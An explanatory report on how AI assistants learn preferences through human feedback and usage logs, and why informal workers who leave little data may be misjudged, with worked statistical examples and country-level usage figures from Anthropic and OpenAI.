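# Whose preferences AI models learn when many users leave little data

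## Informal work, data trails and how models learn preferences

Informal workers are people whose job or business is unregistered, or whose work falls outside labour law and social protection. They include street vendors, domestic workers, home-based garment makers and small farmers, and make up more than half of all workers. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn people's preferences mainly from paid raters who compare answers, users' ratings, and logs of what users do. Informal workers are probably scarce among the raters and users who supply this data.

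That scarcity could make an assistant's predictions of what informal workers want less accurate, with errors in no consistent direction. It could also cause systematic errors, for instance if the assistant gives informal workers the answers that better-documented people prefer. The two problems have different remedies, but few studies directly address which one occurs, because few record whether a user or a rater works informally.

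### What informal work is and how much of it there is

WIEGO, a research and advocacy network for informal workers, distinguishes the informal sector from informal employment, which people often confuse. The informal sector consists of businesses that sell goods or services without formal recognition. Informal employment is broader and covers any activity for pay or profit without formal arrangements, whether inside or outside a registered firm. A hospital cleaner whose employer never enrols her in social insurance counts as an informal worker. So does someone whose employer ignores the laws that are meant to protect them. Our World in Data (2026) stresses that informality is a feature of the job, not the worker, so a woman who cleans a hospital on a formal contract and sells cooked food in the evening is doing informal work only in the evening.

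The latest global estimates come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. According to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), 57.9% of employed people worked informally in 2025, against 57.4% in 2015, and the ILO projects no change for 2026. In numbers of people that means about 2.1 billion this year, as Lennon (2026), in *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*, reports. The regional shares for 2025 lie far apart:

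| Region | Informal share of employment |
|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 87.6% |
| Southern Asia | 85.6% |
| Oceania without Australia and New Zealand | 77.2% |
| Northern Africa | 62.7% |
| Eastern and South-eastern Asia | 53.9% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 51.2% |
| Central Asia | 40.4% |
| Western Asia | 38.5% |
| Northern America and Europe | 8.1% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 1.4% |

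Differences in the design and coverage of national surveys could explain a two-point gap between regions, but probably not an eighty-point gap.

In cities, much of this work falls into a few trades. WIEGO's *occupational groups* page lists more than 76 million domestic workers, most of them women, more than 260 million home-based workers, most of them in Asia, and some 20 million waste pickers. It also lists street vendors and market traders. Farming accounts for roughly a third of all informal jobs, according to an ILO analysis summarised in *Nearly 58% of global workforce still trapped in informal employment*, from the trade outlet People Matters. These farming jobs include the work of smallholders and of relatives who help on the family plot. In most countries the ILO studied, nearly all such family workers are informal.

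### Why surveys miss them

Even surveys designed to find informal businesses overlook a large part of them. Koolwal (2026), in *Surveys on Informal Enterprises*, examines the World Bank's Informal Sector Enterprise Surveys. For these surveys, enumerators divide a city into small blocks, for example 150 metres square, walk through a selection of them and list the unregistered businesses they find. Where they find any, they search outwards until they find no more. They spot a stall on a busy road more easily than a seamstress working in her bedroom, a hawker on the move or a night-market stall that opens after they have gone home.

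A street survey in two Ghanaian cities missed many businesses. In 2022, a second survey covered the same areas but started from households and asked what businesses their members ran. It produced an estimate of about 120,000 enterprises in Kumasi, compared with 68,000 from the street survey, and 89,000 in Tamale, compared with 21,000. The household method could count a jointly owned business twice, but among enterprises in co-owning households, 99% differed in location and owner, so double counting explains little of the gap. In India, 14% of businesses in the street survey were home-based, compared with 44% in a national survey that also listed households. The two Indian surveys define registration differently, which may account for part of that difference. Most enterprise surveys exclude farms.

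Labour statistics rest largely on household surveys, so the ILO's 57.9% is not necessarily too low by a similar margin. Household surveys can also miss work, because one member often answers for the others, questions about the wrong month miss seasonal work, and families may not think of a wife's hours in the shop as work. Still, if enumerators who set out to find these businesses missed three in four in Tamale, a chatbot's rating button would probably miss them too.

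### How an assistant learns what people want

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data, records of which of two or more answers a person preferred, and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

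Professional annotators, usually supplied by specialised vendors, produce the preference data for the most popular models. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks a preference, often on a five-point or eight-point scale, and developers commonly reduce the mark to which answer was preferred. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs about half a million dollars, with deliveries over about six weeks. A company orders its annotator pool, unlike its product's user base, and the pool's make-up depends on whom the vendor can recruit.

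To turn choices into scores, most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose someone asks a model how to price tomatoes that will spoil by tomorrow. Answer A is a page-long plan with a table of costs, and answer B is a two-line rule of thumb. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same result, because only the difference counts.

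In training, developers work backwards from recorded choices to scores. For each comparison, they compute a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose, and they adjust the model to make the average loss small. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if a rater picks A and 1.31 if a rater picks B. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, the best-fitting difference between the scores for A and B is ln(73/27), or almost exactly 1.

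The formula doesn't identify the rater. The fitted scores are the same whether the 27 raters who picked B were undecided and would choose differently tomorrow, or were market traders who would pick B every time. Lambert warns that low agreement among raters may hide differences in context between users, which a preference model can average over without resolving. He also treats as open questions who the raters are, how many people it takes to represent a population, and whether disagreement is noise or signal.

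Deployed assistants also supply data. Explicit feedback consists of ratings that users give deliberately, such as a thumbs-down or a choice between two answers shown side by side. Implicit feedback consists of signals that developers infer from behaviour, such as time on a page, a closed tab or a rephrased question. Some developers train on this material directly, and some algorithms can learn from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings without comparing answers. Other developers use the feedback only to evaluate their models. Developers also replace some human judgements with those of other AI models. The exact mix behind today's leading systems is not public, so it is hard to say how much any group of raters still influences them.

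All of this shapes one model for everybody. Many assistants then personalize their answers by storing notes about a user, such as an occupation, a preferred language or a summary of past conversations, and adding them to the text that the model reads before it answers. These notes give the model more information but don't change the model itself. For a user without such notes, the assistant relies on its prior, which is what it assumes about a person before it has data on them. Preference training has already shaped that prior.

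### Imprecise, or wrong in a consistent direction

A data trail is the recorded behaviour, ratings and transactions from which a system can infer what a person wants. When the trail is short, the result depends on what the system uses in place of the missing data. For example, a hypothetical trader named Adwoa sells tomatoes and onions from a table in Kumasi. She wants answers she can act on before the market opens, and in comparisons like the one above she would choose the two-line rule of thumb 80% of the time.

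If a system estimates this figure only from her own choices, its standard error (the typical size of a miss) is 18 percentage points after five comparisons and under 2 after 500. The early estimate may be 60% or 100%, but across many traders like her the errors largely cancel out. More data from the same person reduces this imprecision.

If the system has no data from Adwoa, it relies on the reward model, which predicts that she will choose the short answer 27% of the time. Ten thousand more raters from the same pool would make that estimate more precise, but no closer to her actual rate of 80%. If other traders share her taste, the system also underestimates how often they would choose short answers. Only data from people like her, or some correction for their absence, would help.

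So the test is whether the errors average out over many people in the group. The Indian survey that Koolwal analyses shows how missing answers can produce a consistent error. About 20% of the businesses could not state their sales for the last month, and 22% could not state their labour costs. Of the businesses that knew neither figure, 34% reported a loss, against 17% of those that knew both. Averaging only the complete answers would probably make informal businesses look healthier than they are.

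Scarce data does not always have this effect, however. In Ghana, the street survey was badly wrong about how many enterprises there were, but it agreed with the household survey that enterprises with a bank account, a mobile phone or fixed premises outside the home tend to have higher sales. An assistant trained on data from few informal workers could likewise be right about them in some respects and wrong in others, so each needs to be checked separately.

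### Four ways of leaving little data

A low-data user is a person whose data trail is too short, or too mixed with other people's, to infer much from. Many informal workers are low-data users, but a home-based programmer without a contract may leave thousands of conversations. Some people outside informal work also leave almost no data, such as a retired judge in Oslo who tried a chatbot once. The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *How AI is reshaping the future of informal work* describes informal workers who find clients over WhatsApp and take mobile payments but remain poorly documented. Adwoa's payments leave a trail with her phone company that the maker of an assistant normally doesn't see.

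Like most people around her, Adwoa may never have used an assistant. If so, she has left no logs, ratings or stored notes, and anything a model applies to her comes from what people have written about market women and from the choices of paid raters. Whether the model's predictions about her are accurate depends on how closely those people resemble her, because she has provided no data that could correct them.

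Her nephew might instead ask on her behalf. This is intermediated use, meaning using a device or service through another person or through a shared phone or account, which is familiar in households with one smartphone. It leaves a data trail, possibly a long one, but the trail is his. He puts her question into English, leaves out that she has no cold storage, and likes the detailed answer because it looks thorough. The assistant's memory stores her question about tomatoes with his exam revision, so a developer who looks at the account sees an active student who occasionally asks about vegetables. Of the four situations, this one seems the most likely to produce a confident and consistent mistake, because nothing in the record indicates that a second person is involved.

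The trader might instead use the assistant herself, for one week, when a glut of tomatoes has halved the price. The questions are her own, so the main problem is that a handful of them gives only an imprecise picture of her preferences. The week is also not typical, and a system that relied on that week's data would wrongly infer that she always sells in a panic. If most traders turn to an assistant only in a crisis, the system would make the same error about all of them.

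Finally, suppose Adwoa asks something every morning for a year and never rates an answer. A developer who trains only on thumbs up and down learns nothing from her, despite her long usage log. A developer who trains on behaviour has to interpret it. When she closes the app after ten seconds, she may have got what she needed or given up. If the developer interprets quick exits by studying users who do rate answers, the interpretation will be right for Adwoa only if she closes the app for the same reasons they do.

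### The proxy problem

People who compile chat logs or hire raters rarely ask whether a person's job comes with social insurance. Researchers record country, income or education, and have to guess from these whether someone works informally.

Education predicts informal work fairly well among workers with the least schooling. In several countries, 90% to 100% of workers without basic schooling are informal, People Matters reports, citing the ILO's analysis. Education is a poor guide at higher levels, and in Brunei a quarter of informal workers have advanced education. The type of employer is not a reliable guide either, since more than half of public-sector jobs in Timor-Leste and Cambodia are informal.

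Low income and informality overlap, but a very low income threshold covers far fewer workers than informality does. Lennon reports that nearly 300 million workers live in extreme poverty, on less than three dollars a day. Even if all of them were informal, they would make up only about one in seven of the world's informal workers. Findings about the very poorest may therefore not hold for other informal workers, such as a trader with a steady stall.

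Country looks like the best of these proxies on paper. In the least developed countries, 88.6% of workers are informal, compared with about half in Latin America. But raters and chatbot users are not a random sample of workers. A Ghanaian who signs up online to compare English answers for pay probably has more schooling and a better internet connection than most traders in Kumasi. Country is therefore a better proxy for whole populations than for the people in AI datasets. If those people's work and lives are more formal and better documented than their neighbours', a comparison between countries will tend to understate any gap between an assistant's guesses and what informal workers want. The error probably runs in this direction, but nobody can confirm that without asking raters and users about their jobs.

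## What theory says about learning from missing and sparse preferences

How far missing records distort an average depends on the size of the missing group and how much its preferences differ from those on record.

### When a whole group is missing

Take a population in which a share *m* of people have left no records. The true average combines the recorded people's average, with weight 1 − *m*, and the missing people's average, with weight *m*. Subtracting it from the recorded average gives the bias:

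$$\text{bias} = m \times (\text{observed mean} - \text{missing mean})$$

Suppose a developer has records of only half the population's preferences, and 30% of the recorded half want short spoken answers, compared with 80% of the unrecorded half. True support is 55%, but a developer who averages the records gets 30% and concludes that most people want something else. The bias is 0.5 × (30 − 80), or −25 percentage points.

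More records from the same half only make the wrong figure look more certain. With 10,000 records, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 29% to 31%.

A large missing group isn't always a problem, though. If the unrecorded half had the same tastes as the recorded half, there would be no bias. If the two groups differed as much as in the example but the missing one made up less than 40% of the population, the estimated average would be wrong but the majority preference would still be correct. The developer can't tell from the records which of these situations applies. With half the population missing and 30% support among the rest, true support could be anywhere from 15% to 65%, depending on how many of the missing people want short spoken answers.

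The formula gives the error in the population's average, which can be small even when the error for the missing group is large. In Northern America and Europe, about 8% of workers are informal, so leaving them all out could shift the average for workers by at most 8 points. But if their tastes differed from other workers' as much as in the example, an assistant that applied the recorded average to them would still be 50 points off.

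Data are "missing not at random" when their absence is related to the missing values themselves. If a server fault deletes a random tenth of all ratings, the rest are still a fair sample. If traders rate less often than office workers, but the traders who rate have the same tastes as those who don't, a developer who knows which users are traders can correct for the gap. But if traders who dislike long written answers give up before they reach the rating button, the recorded traders differ from the missing ones in the preference the developer wants to measure, and knowing who is a trader would not fix that. If nobody has recorded who is a trader, the developer can't correct for the difference in how often the two groups rate either.

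Training a reward model on such data doesn't filter the error out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about a different source of error, raters whose judgements change with their state at the time. Neural networks can often tolerate a lot of random mislabelling, but they tend to learn an error that consistently favours one kind of answer. In the paper's illustration, a tie becomes a 53% preference, which is a score difference of only about 0.12 under the Bradley-Terry formula.

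The next training step can greatly amplify a small difference between groups. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two groups of almost equal size that prefer different answers. A model trained only to maximise the score gives the slightly larger group's answer every time. Developers normally also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, which softens this effect. Still, an error that moves a group's estimated share from just above half to just below it can change the answer everyone gets.

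### What reweighting can repair

If some members of the group did leave records, a developer can reweight the data by counting those records more heavily. The usual weight is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the records. Suppose the under-recorded half of the population supplies 200 of 10,000 records, or 2%. Each of its records gets a weight of 0.5/0.02 = 25, and each of the other 9,800 gets 0.5/0.98, or about 0.51. If the 200 are typical of their half, the estimate rises from 31% to the correct 55%.

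The price is precision, because 200 people now determine half of the result. A standard formula from the statistician Leslie Kish gives the number of equally weighted records that a weighted sample is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{200 \times 25^2 + 9{,}800 \times 0.51^2} \approx 784$$

After weighting, the developer's 10,000 records give about as much precision as 784 would. Weighting is still worthwhile, because it removes a bias of 24 points and the standard error stays below 2 points. But collecting more records from the well-covered half would barely help. Even a million of them would leave the precision below that of 800 records, because the under-recorded half supplied only 200. If that half had supplied 20 of the 10,000 records, the precision would be that of about 80.

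With no records at all, the weight would be 0.5 divided by zero, so there is nothing to reweight.

Reweighting also assumes that the recorded members of a group resemble the unrecorded ones. That seems doubtful for the informal workers who rate chatbot answers online. If only 40% of the 200 recorded workers want short spoken answers, compared with 80% of their half as a whole, the weighted estimate is 35% and still gets the majority preference wrong.

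Reweighting can even make an estimate worse. Suppose 30% of people in each half want short spoken answers, but the 200 records come from a trial of a voice-only service, where 90% of users want them. Reweighting then moves the estimate from 31%, which is almost right, to 60%.

A developer who doesn't know which people work informally has to weight preferences by something else, such as country or education. This removes the bias only if people from the same country with the same education want the same things, whether or not their preferences were recorded.

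### How one reward model combines different groups

A reward model scores many answers, and different groups may rank those answers differently. When a developer fits a single set of scores to everyone's choices, the scores rank answers by their average win rate, meaning how often each answer beats the others. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count, in which a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks lower.

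Kim and colleagues prove the link with a short argument. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer *i* satisfies

$$\sum_{j \neq i} P(i \succ j) = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

The left side adds up the answer's actual win rates against every other answer, and the right side is the total that the model predicts. The right side is larger for answers with higher scores, so an answer with a higher total win rate must also have a higher score. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair of answers equally often.

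For example, suppose the tomato-pricing raters also see a third answer (C), a request for more details. Office workers rank the page-long plan (A) above the two-line rule of thumb (B), and B above C. Traders rank B above C, and C above A. If traders supply a share *s* of the data, A's average win rate is 1 − *s* and B's is (1 + *s*)/2. B therefore gets the highest score once traders supply more than a third of the data.

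| Answer | Average win rate if traders supply 40% of the data | If traders supply 20% |
|---|---|---|
| A, the page-long plan | 60% | 80% |
| B, the two-line rule | 70% | 60% |
| C, the question | 20% | 10% |

If traders make up 40% of the population but only 20% of the records, that gap is enough to change the winner from B to A, the answer traders like least.

The Borda count can give a minority its favourite answer if other people like that answer reasonably well and the minority's records are in the data. When traders supply 40% of the data, most people still prefer A to B, but B wins because office workers rank it second while traders rank A last.

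Which answer scores highest also depends on which answers raters compare. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups and three answers, here called X, Y and Z. One group values them at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4, so Y has the highest average value. Y also gets the highest score when Z makes up 2% of the answers that raters compare. When Z makes up 4%, X scores higher than Y, although nobody's preferences have changed.

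To see how common this is, Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They grouped respondents by party leaning, estimated how much each group valued each option, and calculated the Borda ranking for different mixes of options. Changing the mix could alter the ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the winner in 136. These results are evidence about the rule and don't show what informal workers want, but they suggest that a developer could recruit traders in the right proportion and still get a different winner by changing which answers the traders compare.

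### One comparison per person

Even if every group is represented proportionally, a developer may have too little data from each person. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, cite a January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of chatbot answers. The dataset contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. A single vote shows which answer someone picked, but not how much the difference mattered to them.

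Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much users can lose from this. They assume that each answer gives each user a benefit, or utility, between 0 and 1. Distortion is the highest average utility any model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained model. A distortion of 1 means the trained model achieves that highest average, and a distortion of 2 means it achieves half of it.

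The proof uses a population like this. About a fifth of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from any other. The rest get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from any other. Suppose users pick an answer with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99% of comparisons, but are less consistent when the utilities are closer. The small group then almost always picks the special answer over any other, and the large group picks it 38% of the time.

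Together, the two groups pick the special answer in exactly half of all its comparisons. Comparisons between the other answers also split evenly, so the data look like coin tosses. The special answer would give an average utility of about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for any other. But if there are many answers and each person votes once, no method can identify the special answer, however many people vote. Nobody is missing from this population, so reweighting would not help.

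In general, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

where β measures how closely people's choices follow their utilities. At β = 1, people choose a useful answer over a useless one only 73% of the time, and the bound is 1.08. At β = 5, they do so 99% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. It may seem odd that more reliable choices make the problem worse. The reason is that inconsistent choices reveal when little is at stake, whereas people who always pick the better answer choose the same way whether the difference is large or small.

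These figures are worst cases, and many real populations would lose less. The loss also depends on the training method. Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average, achieves the bound. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback can do much worse. Its worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β if the trained model has to stay close to its starting point and raters compare answers very different from those the starting model tends to give.

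A newer result is more favourable to the standard method. Oko and colleagues analysed a version of it that cuts off extreme rewards, and found that its worst-case distortion grows only in proportion to β when raters compare answers drawn from the starting model (reported in Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*).

Asking the same people again can separate undecided raters from those with a firm preference. Suppose a short answer gets 27% of the votes. If everyone picks it 27% of the time, a person who votes twice on the same pair will pick it both times in about 7% of cases. If 27% of people always pick it, that will happen in 27% of cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that developers can't use anonymous votes to learn which answer has the highest average value. They use pairs of votes from the same person to estimate how much people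 differ, which allows a partial correction.

Aiyer and Shao calculate how many repeated votes developers need to rank models by average utility. With a simple method, distinguishing models whose average utilities are ten times closer together can take a hundred times as many votes from each user on each task. Better methods need only a fixed number of extra votes for the same tenfold change, and one of them uses a small constant number on average. But the number of users still has to grow as the gap shrinks. The results assume that users are a random sample of the population and that each repeated vote is independent. The second assumption fails if a user remembers her last choice and repeats it.

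If office workers vote many times and traders vote only once, a developer can learn how strongly the office workers feel but has to guess how strongly the traders do.

Training on comparisons can fall short of the best result even when the comparisons are unlimited and error-free and the raters all agree. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove that, under these conditions, it can do so by a factor that grows at least with the square root of the number of strategies the model can choose from. In one of their examples, the strategy with the highest total utility across three questions isn't the best for any single question, and the Borda count selects a different strategy. They conclude that developers also need people to score how good an answer is.

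### Guarantees for named groups

An assistant with user accounts can give different users different answers. Brodkey and colleagues use this to protect groups as well as the population average. A developer names the groups in advance, and groups such as women, people over 60 and traders can overlap. The algorithm keeps a mix of answers for each group and gives each user a blend of the mixes for her groups. After each comparison, it updates the mix for every group the rater belongs to.

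With enough data, each group's distortion stays within the bound from Gölz and colleagues, even if each user provides only one comparison. Each group's distortion is measured against the best single mix of answers for its own members. If almost all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the model can move far enough from its starting point to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Informal workers are a broad group and probably have many different favourites, so a narrower group such as market traders might get a better guarantee.

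Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, from which they simulated one comparison per person. They compared results across six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. Average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08 with the algorithm, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning on everyone's data together and 1.12 for serving coffees at random. Learning from everyone together raised the overall average, but several groups would have done better with a random coffee. The researchers chose the groups partly after looking at some of the data, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other groups.

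The guarantee's assumptions are a bigger concern for informal workers. It requires comparisons from a random sample of the people the assistant will serve, so it doesn't cover people who never give feedback. The system also has to know which groups each user belongs to, both in training and in use. A stored note about a user's trade could supply that information, but only for people who already use the assistant and have told it what they do.

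The guarantee is also weaker for groups that supply fewer comparisons. The error bound shrinks roughly with the square root of their number, so the bound for a group with 200 of 10,000 comparisons is about seven times that for a group with 9,800. In a setting like the coffee test, with four answers, six groups and 95% confidence, the smaller group's bound exceeds the largest possible error, so it guarantees nothing for that group. The algorithm can do much better in practice, as it did in the coffee test with about 3,000 training comparisons in total.

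### Can comparisons reveal a group's true size?

If nobody has recorded who works informally, a developer might hope to infer group sizes from the comparisons themselves. Kim and colleagues propose one such method, population-proportional alignment, which defines each group by its favourite answer. People whose favourite is B choose it whenever it is offered, so their share of the raters can't be larger than B's lowest win rate. The method calculates this limit for each answer and then gives each answer at a rate proportional to its limit.

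In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, standard reinforcement learning from human feedback recommended only one film, so people with other favourites never had theirs recommended. On average across runs, the new method recommended each group's favourite at least 49% as often as it would if recommendations were proportional to group size. But its recommendations beat a randomly chosen film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for the standard method.

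However, an upper limit isn't an estimate of a group's size. Kim and colleagues themselves give an example of two different populations that produce identical comparisons:

- In one population, a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, A, C, and a third rank them C, A, B.
- In the other, two thirds rank them A, B, C and one third rank them C, B, A.

In both populations, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each two thirds of the time. But B is the favourite of a third of the first population and of nobody in the second. The method's upper limit for B is one third in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two populations.

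Missing people pose a more basic problem. In the earlier example, traders make up 40% of the population but supply 20% of the records. The method's upper limits are 80% for A, 20% for B and 0% for C, so it gives B 20% of the time. This matches the raters exactly but is half of what the traders' share of the population would justify. The claim that developers can infer population shares from comparisons therefore holds only in part, and only for the population of raters. To learn that traders are under-represented, a developer needs outside information, such as a labour force survey, and has to know which raters are traders.

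### One person with few choices

A system with a few choices from a person can combine them with its prior. Suppose it is estimating how often Adwoa, the tomato seller, picks a long written answer over a short one. Her true rate is 20%. The system's prior, based on all its users, is a Beta(14, 6) distribution with a mean of 70%. This prior has the same effect as 20 earlier choices, 14 of them for the long answer.

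After *n* real choices, the system adds these to the 20 imaginary ones. Since Adwoa picks the long answer 20% of the time, the expected estimate is

$$\frac{14 + 0.2n}{20 + n}$$

This is 60% after 5 choices and first falls below one half after 14, when the system would on average predict that she prefers the short answer. After 100 choices it is still 28%. The error is the original gap of 50 points multiplied by 20/(20 + *n*), so it shrinks slowly and always pulls the estimate towards the average user's rate. The errors would not cancel out across a thousand traders with the same true rate and five choices each, and their average estimate would be about 60%.

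The system would also be too confident. If she picks the long answer once in her first five choices, the system estimates her rate at 60%, with a standard deviation of just under 10 points. Her true rate is about four standard deviations away.

Developers use such priors because they help most users. Someone whose true rate is close to 70% gets a good estimate from the start, whereas an estimate from five of her own choices could easily be 40% or 100%. But for a person who differs from most users, the prior can make the estimate less accurate.

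A prior based on Adwoa's own group removes most of the error. Suppose traders pick the long answer 25% of the time on average, and the system uses a Beta(5, 15) prior, which also counts as 20 earlier choices. The table shows the typical error for Adwoa in percentage points, including both the pull of the prior and the randomness of her choices:

| Choices observed | Her choices alone | Prior from all users | Prior from traders |
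|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 40 | 5 |
| 20 | 9 | 25 | 5 |
| 100 | 4 | 9 | 3 |

Even after 100 choices, the estimate that uses the prior from all users is worse than one based on the user's choices alone. Language models don't normally use this formula, so only experiments can show whether they misjudge users with little data in the same way.

A prior from traders would still be wrong for some of them. If a trader picks long answers 70% of the time, her estimate would start at 25% and stay too low for a while. But if the prior matches traders as a whole, such errors cancel out across the group.

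To use such a prior, a developer needs records from typical traders and has to know that Adwoa is one. If the only traders on record are better connected and pick the long answer 60% of the time, the prior for traders starts at 60%. For Adwoa, that is only slightly better than the 70% from the prior for all users.

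## Who appears in usage logs and who leaves ratings

An assistant's logs cover only the people who use it, and usage varies widely between countries. Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, publish comparisons of usage per person by country. Neither company's comparison separates informal workers from other users, so these figures give only a rough idea of where informal workers are likely to be missing from the logs.

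### Usage per person by country

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, divides each country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A country scores 1 if the two shares are equal. In September 2025, Anthropic reported scores of 4.6 for Singapore and 2.9 for Canada, but 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Use per working-age person was therefore about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria.

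Australia ranked first in per-capita Claude use in the June 2026 edition, with more than six times the use its population would predict (Tarre, 2026, *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*). That edition, *Cadences* (Anthropic, 2026), draws on conversations from every day, whereas earlier editions each used a single week. The March report, for example, used conversations from 5 to 12 February (Anthropic, 2026). Daily sampling should give a fairer picture of people whose work is seasonal, such as farmers.

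A country with a low score can still have many users. India accounted for 5.8% of all Claude use in November 2025, second only to the United States, but Anthropic describes adoption there as concentrated.

OpenAI regularly publishes statistics called Signals, which rank countries by messages per person. For the first release, OpenAI sampled 100,000 messages a month from adults with individual accounts and divided each country's share by its population. It also added random noise to protect users' privacy. A country that sends 0.1% of all messages would have about 300 messages a quarter in this sample. Chance alone would typically move that count by about 6%, so small changes in rank may mean little.

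OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists the ten countries that rose most in the first quarter:

| Country | Rank, end of 2025 | Rank, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 15 | 11 |
| Costa Rica | 38 | 33 |
| Japan | 43 | 35 |
| Brazil | 47 | 42 |
| Dominican Republic | 53 | 44 |
| Mexico | 60 | 54 |
| Haiti | 91 | 82 |
| Myanmar | 99 | 94 |
| Tanzania | 102 | 96 |
| Papua New Guinea | 109 | 104 |

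OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose the most in rank among 144 countries in the second quarter. The series now runs to September 2026 (OpenAI, *Signals individual data*, 2026). Ranks don't measure the gaps between countries, so Tanzania could send half as many messages per person as Brazil, or a twentieth.

Both companies measure how much people use an assistant, so one person who sends 500 messages counts as much as a hundred people who send five each. Microsoft instead estimates the share of working-age people who use AI at all. According to *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), Microsoft starts with usage data mostly from Windows computers, then adjusts for the overlap between desktop and mobile use. People who own only a phone leave no Windows data, so the estimate may be least reliable for them.

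### How much national income explains

Richer countries use Claude more. Anthropic found that 1% higher GDP per person was associated with a 0.7% higher Claude usage score. On that trend, a country with a tenth of another's GDP per person would have about a fifth of its score. In January 2026, Anthropic again concluded that GDP per person explains the uneven adoption across countries well.

Strauss (2026), in *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?*, disagrees. He divided the countries into three equal groups by income and fitted a separate line to each. He also removed the Seychelles, whose score was many times that of any similar country, plausibly because people elsewhere were routing traffic through it. Among the remaining 37 middle-income countries, income explained only about 17% of the variation in scores, and the slope fell from 0.71 to 0.44. Strauss suggests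 that education, internet access, language or regulation may matter more. People in some of these countries may also prefer ChatGPT.

Some of that drop comes from splitting the countries up. If income explained 60% of the variation across all countries, with countries spread evenly along the income scale and the same line fitting all of them, it would explain only about 14% within the middle third. Incomes there differ much less, while everything else varies just as much. The lower slope is better evidence for Strauss's view, but 37 countries are too few to estimate it precisely. His figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8, which includes Anthropic's estimate.

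Strauss has shown that income is a poor guide to which of two middle-income countries uses Claude more. National income would therefore be little help to a developer correcting for gaps in its logs among those countries. His finding doesn't show that the gap between rich and poor countries is unrelated to income.

### Faster growth in less developed countries

ChatGPT's user base is shifting towards poorer countries. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) groups countries by the Human Development Index, a UN measure of income, schooling and life expectancy. Countries with lower scores have had the fastest relative growth in weekly users since July 2023. By continent, growth has been fastest in Africa and Asia.

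The number of ChatGPT users has grown fastest in less developed countries, so people there make up a larger share of users than they did three years ago, and logs from 2023 would underrepresent them today. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have gained share fastest.

OpenAI compares each group with its own starting point, so the growth rates don't show how large the remaining gap is. Suppose weekly users rise from 1 to 20 per 1,000 people in a poor country and from 50 to 300 in a rich one. The rich country goes from having 50 times as many users per person to 15 times as many, but the difference grows from 49 to 280 users per 1,000 people. The ratio matters more for a model trained on everyone's logs together, and in this example it improves.

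The per-person ranks show the same trend for some very poor countries, including Haiti and Tanzania, and OpenAI says the global gap is narrowing. Claude's data are less encouraging. Strauss found that between August and November 2025, the median country's score rose by 26% in the high-income group, 22% in the low-income group and 14% in the middle group. Three months is a short period, but the comparison suggests that ChatGPT's growth in poorer countries may not extend to every assistant.

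### What a national average can't show

A country's score is an average of its formal and informal workers, leaving aside people without jobs. If a share *q* of workers are informal, then

$$\text{national score} = (1-q) \times \text{formal workers' score} + q \times \text{informal workers' score}$$

Neither a country's level of use nor its growth shows whether any informal workers use Claude. In a country with Nigeria's score of 0.2, where 88% of workers are informal (about the average for Sub-Saharan Africa), formal and informal workers could both have a score of 0.2. But if no informal workers used Claude, formal workers would need a score of only 0.2/0.12, or about 1.7, well below Canada's. If the national score then doubled, formal workers could account for the whole increase by reaching 3.3, a little above Canada's score.

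Regional figures might help, since informal work is more common in some areas than others. But in its first Signals release, OpenAI ranked regions only within the United States.

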